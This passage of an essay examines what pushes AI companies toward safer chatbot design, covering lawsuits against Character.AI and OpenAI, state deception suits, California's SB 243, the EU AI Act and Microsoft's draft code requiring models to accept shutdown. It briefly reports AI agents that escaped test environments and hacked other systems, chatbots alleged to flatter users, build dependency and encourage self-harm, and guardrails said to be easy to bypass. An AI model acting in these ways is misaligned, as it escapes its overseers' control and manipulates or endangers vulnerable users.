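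The stories may have given participants ideas as well as motivation, since the software was designed to cover several kinds of harm. What participants did later is a better test. Two months afterwards, the team wrote to 25 of them and nine replied. All six who had read the striking stories reported changes, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking labels more strictly, while the other three reported no specific change. People who had done something were probably more likely to reply, and nobody checked what they reported. A data scientist could also make most of these changes without asking an employer to give up revenue.

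### Where commercial pressure comes in

Lack of power to act is one of Ruster's four barriers, and persuading a data scientist does not remove it. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) studied why organisations escape accountability for AI. They used 15 academic papers and 27 interviews, 13 with people in technical jobs, seven with people in law and seven with people working on AI's social side. They labelled passages by theme and found 43 about organisations putting profit or speed ahead of accountability, 20 of them in the interviews, though this count reflects the amount of material on the theme rather than how common the problem is.

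Their material suggests three ways this happens. When a company is racing to release a product, a review looks like a delay. When it treats its uses of AI as trade secrets, outsiders cannot trace a fault to a decision. And when several companies contribute to a product, each can blame another. One engineer gave the hypothetical example of Boeing blaming a supplier for a failure. A researcher on AI auditing added that start-ups care little because they expect critics to watch the large companies.

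Nguyen and colleagues conclude that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try, until those arrangements change. Interviews cannot establish this, because the serious difficulties that the professionals described may be solvable even if nobody has solved them yet.

Removing the profit motive would not guarantee a safer design, because people who share an ethical purpose can still disagree about what it requires. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people who design or govern AI for fighting human trafficking, a field where most share a strong ethical purpose. The interviewees disagreed about what that purpose required. A feature of an escort advertisement that an investigator treats as a sign of trafficking may also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work, so a tool that finds more victims may also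 expose more people to wrongful surveillance. An investigator trained to gather evidence and a support worker trained to protect people may weigh that risk differently, and only some of their concerns end up in the software.

### A promise the company makes to itself

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Some customers will dislike a model that fails a task a rival's model would complete, so Microsoft could lose business.

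Microsoft's draft code does not yet commit the company to much. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The rules that THE Journal describes govern how a model behaves towards the people in charge of it, so a chatbot could obey all of them and still flatter a lonely user every evening. Because Microsoft wrote the code itself, it can also rewrite it, as Google did with its promise on weapons.

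Consumer-protection law lets officials sue a company that misleads its customers, so a company takes a legal risk if it advertises a standard and then ignores it. That legal risk gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague.

Customers might also enforce a promise by leaving. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, gives the example of Wi-Fi hotspots, which manufacturers submit to compatibility tests because nobody would buy one that worked with only some devices. He argues that neither the market nor the law is yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable. Customers may also stay with a chatbot because it has made them dependent on it.

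### Suing over a design

In American law, a claimant alleging a design defect must generally show that the item is a product, that its design made it unreasonably dangerous, and that the danger caused the injury. Many courts also require the claimant to show that the maker could reasonably have used a safer design. A claimant therefore has a stronger case if they can point to research on a workable age check, or on a plainer chatbot that people found equally helpful.

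The leading example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Character.AI let people talk to companion characters, most of them created by other users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders, Google and Google's parent Alphabet, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records published by an app maker, describes the judge's decision. The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech ruled out all the claims, and that the app was not a product.

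In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She dismissed Alphabet from the case, along with the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age verification and reporting tools, rather than claims about the ideas or expressions in it. At that stage she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

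Some aspects of an app are easier than others to classify as a defect or as expression. A missing age check is clearly part of the app's design, while a single sentence from a character looks more like expression. A general tendency to flatter or declare love is harder to classify because the company produces it through training and instructions, but users encounter it only as words.

No court will settle that question in Garcia's case. The parties reported an agreement in principle in January 2026, and the plaintiffs permanently dropped the case on 15 October. The terms of the agreement are not on the public docket. Three other family suits against the company ended the same way that month. Moen reports that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

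The next rulings may come from San Francisco. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI by 1 December. In that family's case, a father alleges that ChatGPT's dark philosophical discussions led his 15-year-old son to suicide. Gibson's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes other recent suits that claim product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Causation will be hard to prove in many of them, because a person in crisis usually has other troubles. OpenAI's records of the conversations may be the best evidence for either side.

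### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own states' courts, after Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. A state that sues over deception usually doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular person's death, so its case is easier to prove than a family's.

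The states' complaints do discuss design. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. They also allege that some guardrails are easy to bypass, and that the company tested new models too little before release and collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

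OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It mentioned parental controls and break reminders, and said no system could be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails. No court had ruled on any of the state suits by late October.

A deception claim may not lead to a safer product, because a company can answer it either by making the product match its advertising or by promising less. If OpenAI stopped telling parents that ChatGPT was suitable for teenagers, the states would lose part of their case, and teenagers might keep using the same chatbot. How much the suits change the design will depend on what a court orders or a settlement requires.

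Their effect on other companies depends partly on a calculation. A company that considers only its own finances will adopt a safer design if

cost of the design < fall in the chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

The states' approach had already won $942 million from Meta over its social media products. Suppose a chatbot company thinks a safer design would reduce its chance of a similar penalty from 8% to 3%. That reduction is worth about $47 million to the company, so it would give up $30 million in revenue for it, but not $60 million. A start-up with only $20 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so the same reduction is worth only $1 million to it. Large penalties therefore influence large companies most, and lawmakers who want small companies to adopt safer designs too may need rules that apply before anyone is hurt.

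### Laws that name the design

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is such a law. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs through human-like conversation, and exempts software that a business uses only for customer service. The law probably wouldn't cover the housing charity's eviction chatbot. The European Union's AI Act is much broader, but some of its rules affect chatbot design.

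| Subject | California's SB 243 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing it is a machine | A clear notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human | Chatbots designed so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol for preventing such content and referring users to crisis services | No rule specific to chatbots |
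| Children | For users known to be minors, a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit material | A ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age where significant harm is likely |
| Manipulation | No general rule | A ban on manipulative techniques that distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation | National authorities, and the European Commission for general-purpose models |

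Both laws are stricter about disclosure than about the chatbot's manner. SB 243 doesn't forbid flattery or declarations of love, and its rules for minors apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor, which may discourage companies from finding out. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that a reply came from AI did not significantly weaken the effect of flattery. A company could therefore comply with the notice rule without removing an important cause of harm. The European ban on manipulation addresses the chatbot's manner more directly, but officials would have to show that this manner distorted people's behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm.

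There has been too little enforcement to judge either law. The only substantive ruling in Moen's review, Judge Conway's, came before SB 243 took effect. In Europe, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of 4 December, it was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Those would concern AI agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems, not the way chatbots treat lonely or distressed users.

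### From a death to an age check

Character.AI's treatment of teenagers is the clearest case of a design change that followed harm and a lawsuit.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Investors value Character.AI at more than $1 billion, although it has no revenue |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues over her son's death |
| December 2024 | Two parents in Texas sue on behalf of their children |
| May 2025 | Judge Conway lets most of Garcia's claims proceed and mentions the alleged lack of age verification |
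| September 2025 | A family in Colorado sues |
| Late 2025 | Character.AI restricts minors' access to chats and introduces age checks |
| January 2026 | Garcia and the defendants report an agreement in principle |
| October 2026 | Character.AI files for bankruptcy, and Garcia's case ends |

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, point out that the company restricted minors' chats before any individual lawsuit was resolved. They credit media scrutiny and regulatory pressure, and note that campaigners had coordinated similar suits to show that the harm was not isolated. The company could also respond quickly because age verification was already available.

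Outside pressure probably played some part in Character.AI's decision to restrict minors. The company introduced the protection that the judge had mentioned as allegedly missing. In its bankruptcy announcement, quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, it cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". However, the order of events does not prove that the suits caused the change. Character.AI might have had commercial reasons for it, and there is no other company here to compare it with.

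Critics who call RAI reactive can fairly cite this case. A company that had attracted teenagers to companion characters could have foreseen that some would be vulnerable, and it could have checked their ages with existing technology. The protection came too late for Garcia's son. The case also supports the view that outside pressure works, because the company changed the product without a verdict. These readings are compatible, since the company failed to act on its own and outsiders then got it to protect later users.

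Outside pressure would do more good if other companies changed their products before anyone sued them. Kun draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who argued that people often adjust their conduct because they expect criticism. OpenAI's teen product may be an example, but it is ambiguous because families and the state of Florida had sued OpenAI before the launch. A clearer example would be a small companion-chatbot company that faced no complaints but introduced age checks after reading about Character.AI.

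It is unclear whether the change made children safer. Kentucky's attorney general has also sued Character.AI, and a newly unredacted version of the complaint alleges that in 2025 its chatbots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour after the company added safeguards. One journalist's tests cannot rule out rare failures, and nobody has reported how many teenagers got past the age check or moved to another service. The company is now looking for a buyer, who may not keep all of these measures.

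### When the people affected push back

Pi and colleagues also studied how such campaigns go in general. They gathered 87 candidate cases from the AI Incident Database, earlier research and news reports. They kept 43 in which people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and used public documents to trace what each side did. Three researchers coded the cases and discussed the 12 they disagreed on.

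| Case | What people contested | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| British school-leaving grades | An algorithm that set students' grades in 2020 | The government withdrew it the same year |
| An American eating-disorder charity | A chatbot that users said gave harmful advice | The charity first denied a user's complaint, then shut the chatbot down |
| Idaho's disability support | A secret formula for setting people's care budgets | The state agreed to replace it in 2017 but had not finished by 2026 |
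| Clearview AI in Europe | A face-recognition company's use of people's photographs | Regulators issued fines, which the company has largely avoided paying |
| Google's Project Nimbus | A contract with the Israeli government, which employees opposed | Google kept the contract |

Organisations resisted in similar ways. Some denied responsibility, as when Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Others denied the harm, refused to reveal how a system worked, or granted exceptions to people who complained without changing the system. The state of Idaho called its formula a trade secret. The people whose budgets the state had cut then successfully argued that it had given them no fair chance to challenge the decision.

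Campaigns moved fastest when the harm was plain and people could trace it to one organisation that had an easy alternative. For example, the government could replace the grading algorithm with teachers' assessments, but Google could not easily leave Project Nimbus because its contract barred it from withdrawing services. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented cases for their variety, so their collection is not a basis for calculating how often campaigns succeed.

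Dependence on chatbots is hard to campaign against because it develops slowly, has several possible causes, and comes partly from the qualities that make a chatbot attractive. People who suffer from it may not think of themselves as victims or know anyone else in the same position. Campaigners can therefore get a company to add an age check more easily than they can get it to make its product less engaging for adults, even if making it less engaging would help more people.

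### What voluntary improvement would look like

Companies often say they improve safety because it is right, and sometimes this may be true. The records that would show their reasons usually stay internal, as they have in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissed researchers, but outsiders can see when a company acted and what it gave up.

In a convincing case, the company would make a change that reduced use or revenue while facing no related lawsuit, public scandal or pending law. It would keep the change for at least a year while competitors went without, and let outsiders check that the new design worked as described. Moonshot partly met this test when it removed cyberattack material from a model's training data, since it gave up some of the model's measured ability. But many governments would like to restrict hacking skill, so Moonshot may also have wanted to avoid trouble with them.

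Researchers could look for a pattern across the industry by using release notes and archived versions of the products to list every safety-related change the main chatbot companies made over several years. For each change, they would record whether a related lawsuit, investigation, proposed law or major news story had appeared in the previous six months. Such events are now frequent, so some would precede a change by chance. The researchers would therefore need to check how often they also precede ordinary changes, such as a new menu. If safety changes clustered after these events and ordinary changes did not, outside pressure would be the better explanation.

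Where a company introduces a safer design can also indicate why it did so. If it gives break reminders only to users in California, it is almost certainly responding to the law. If it gives them to everyone, it may believe in them, or it may find one version cheaper to maintain. Reminders cost so little that offering them everywhere doesn't show which reason applies. A company that removed flattery worldwide, published the resulting fall in use and kept the change anyway would be much better evidence that some developers adopt safer designs without being forced to.
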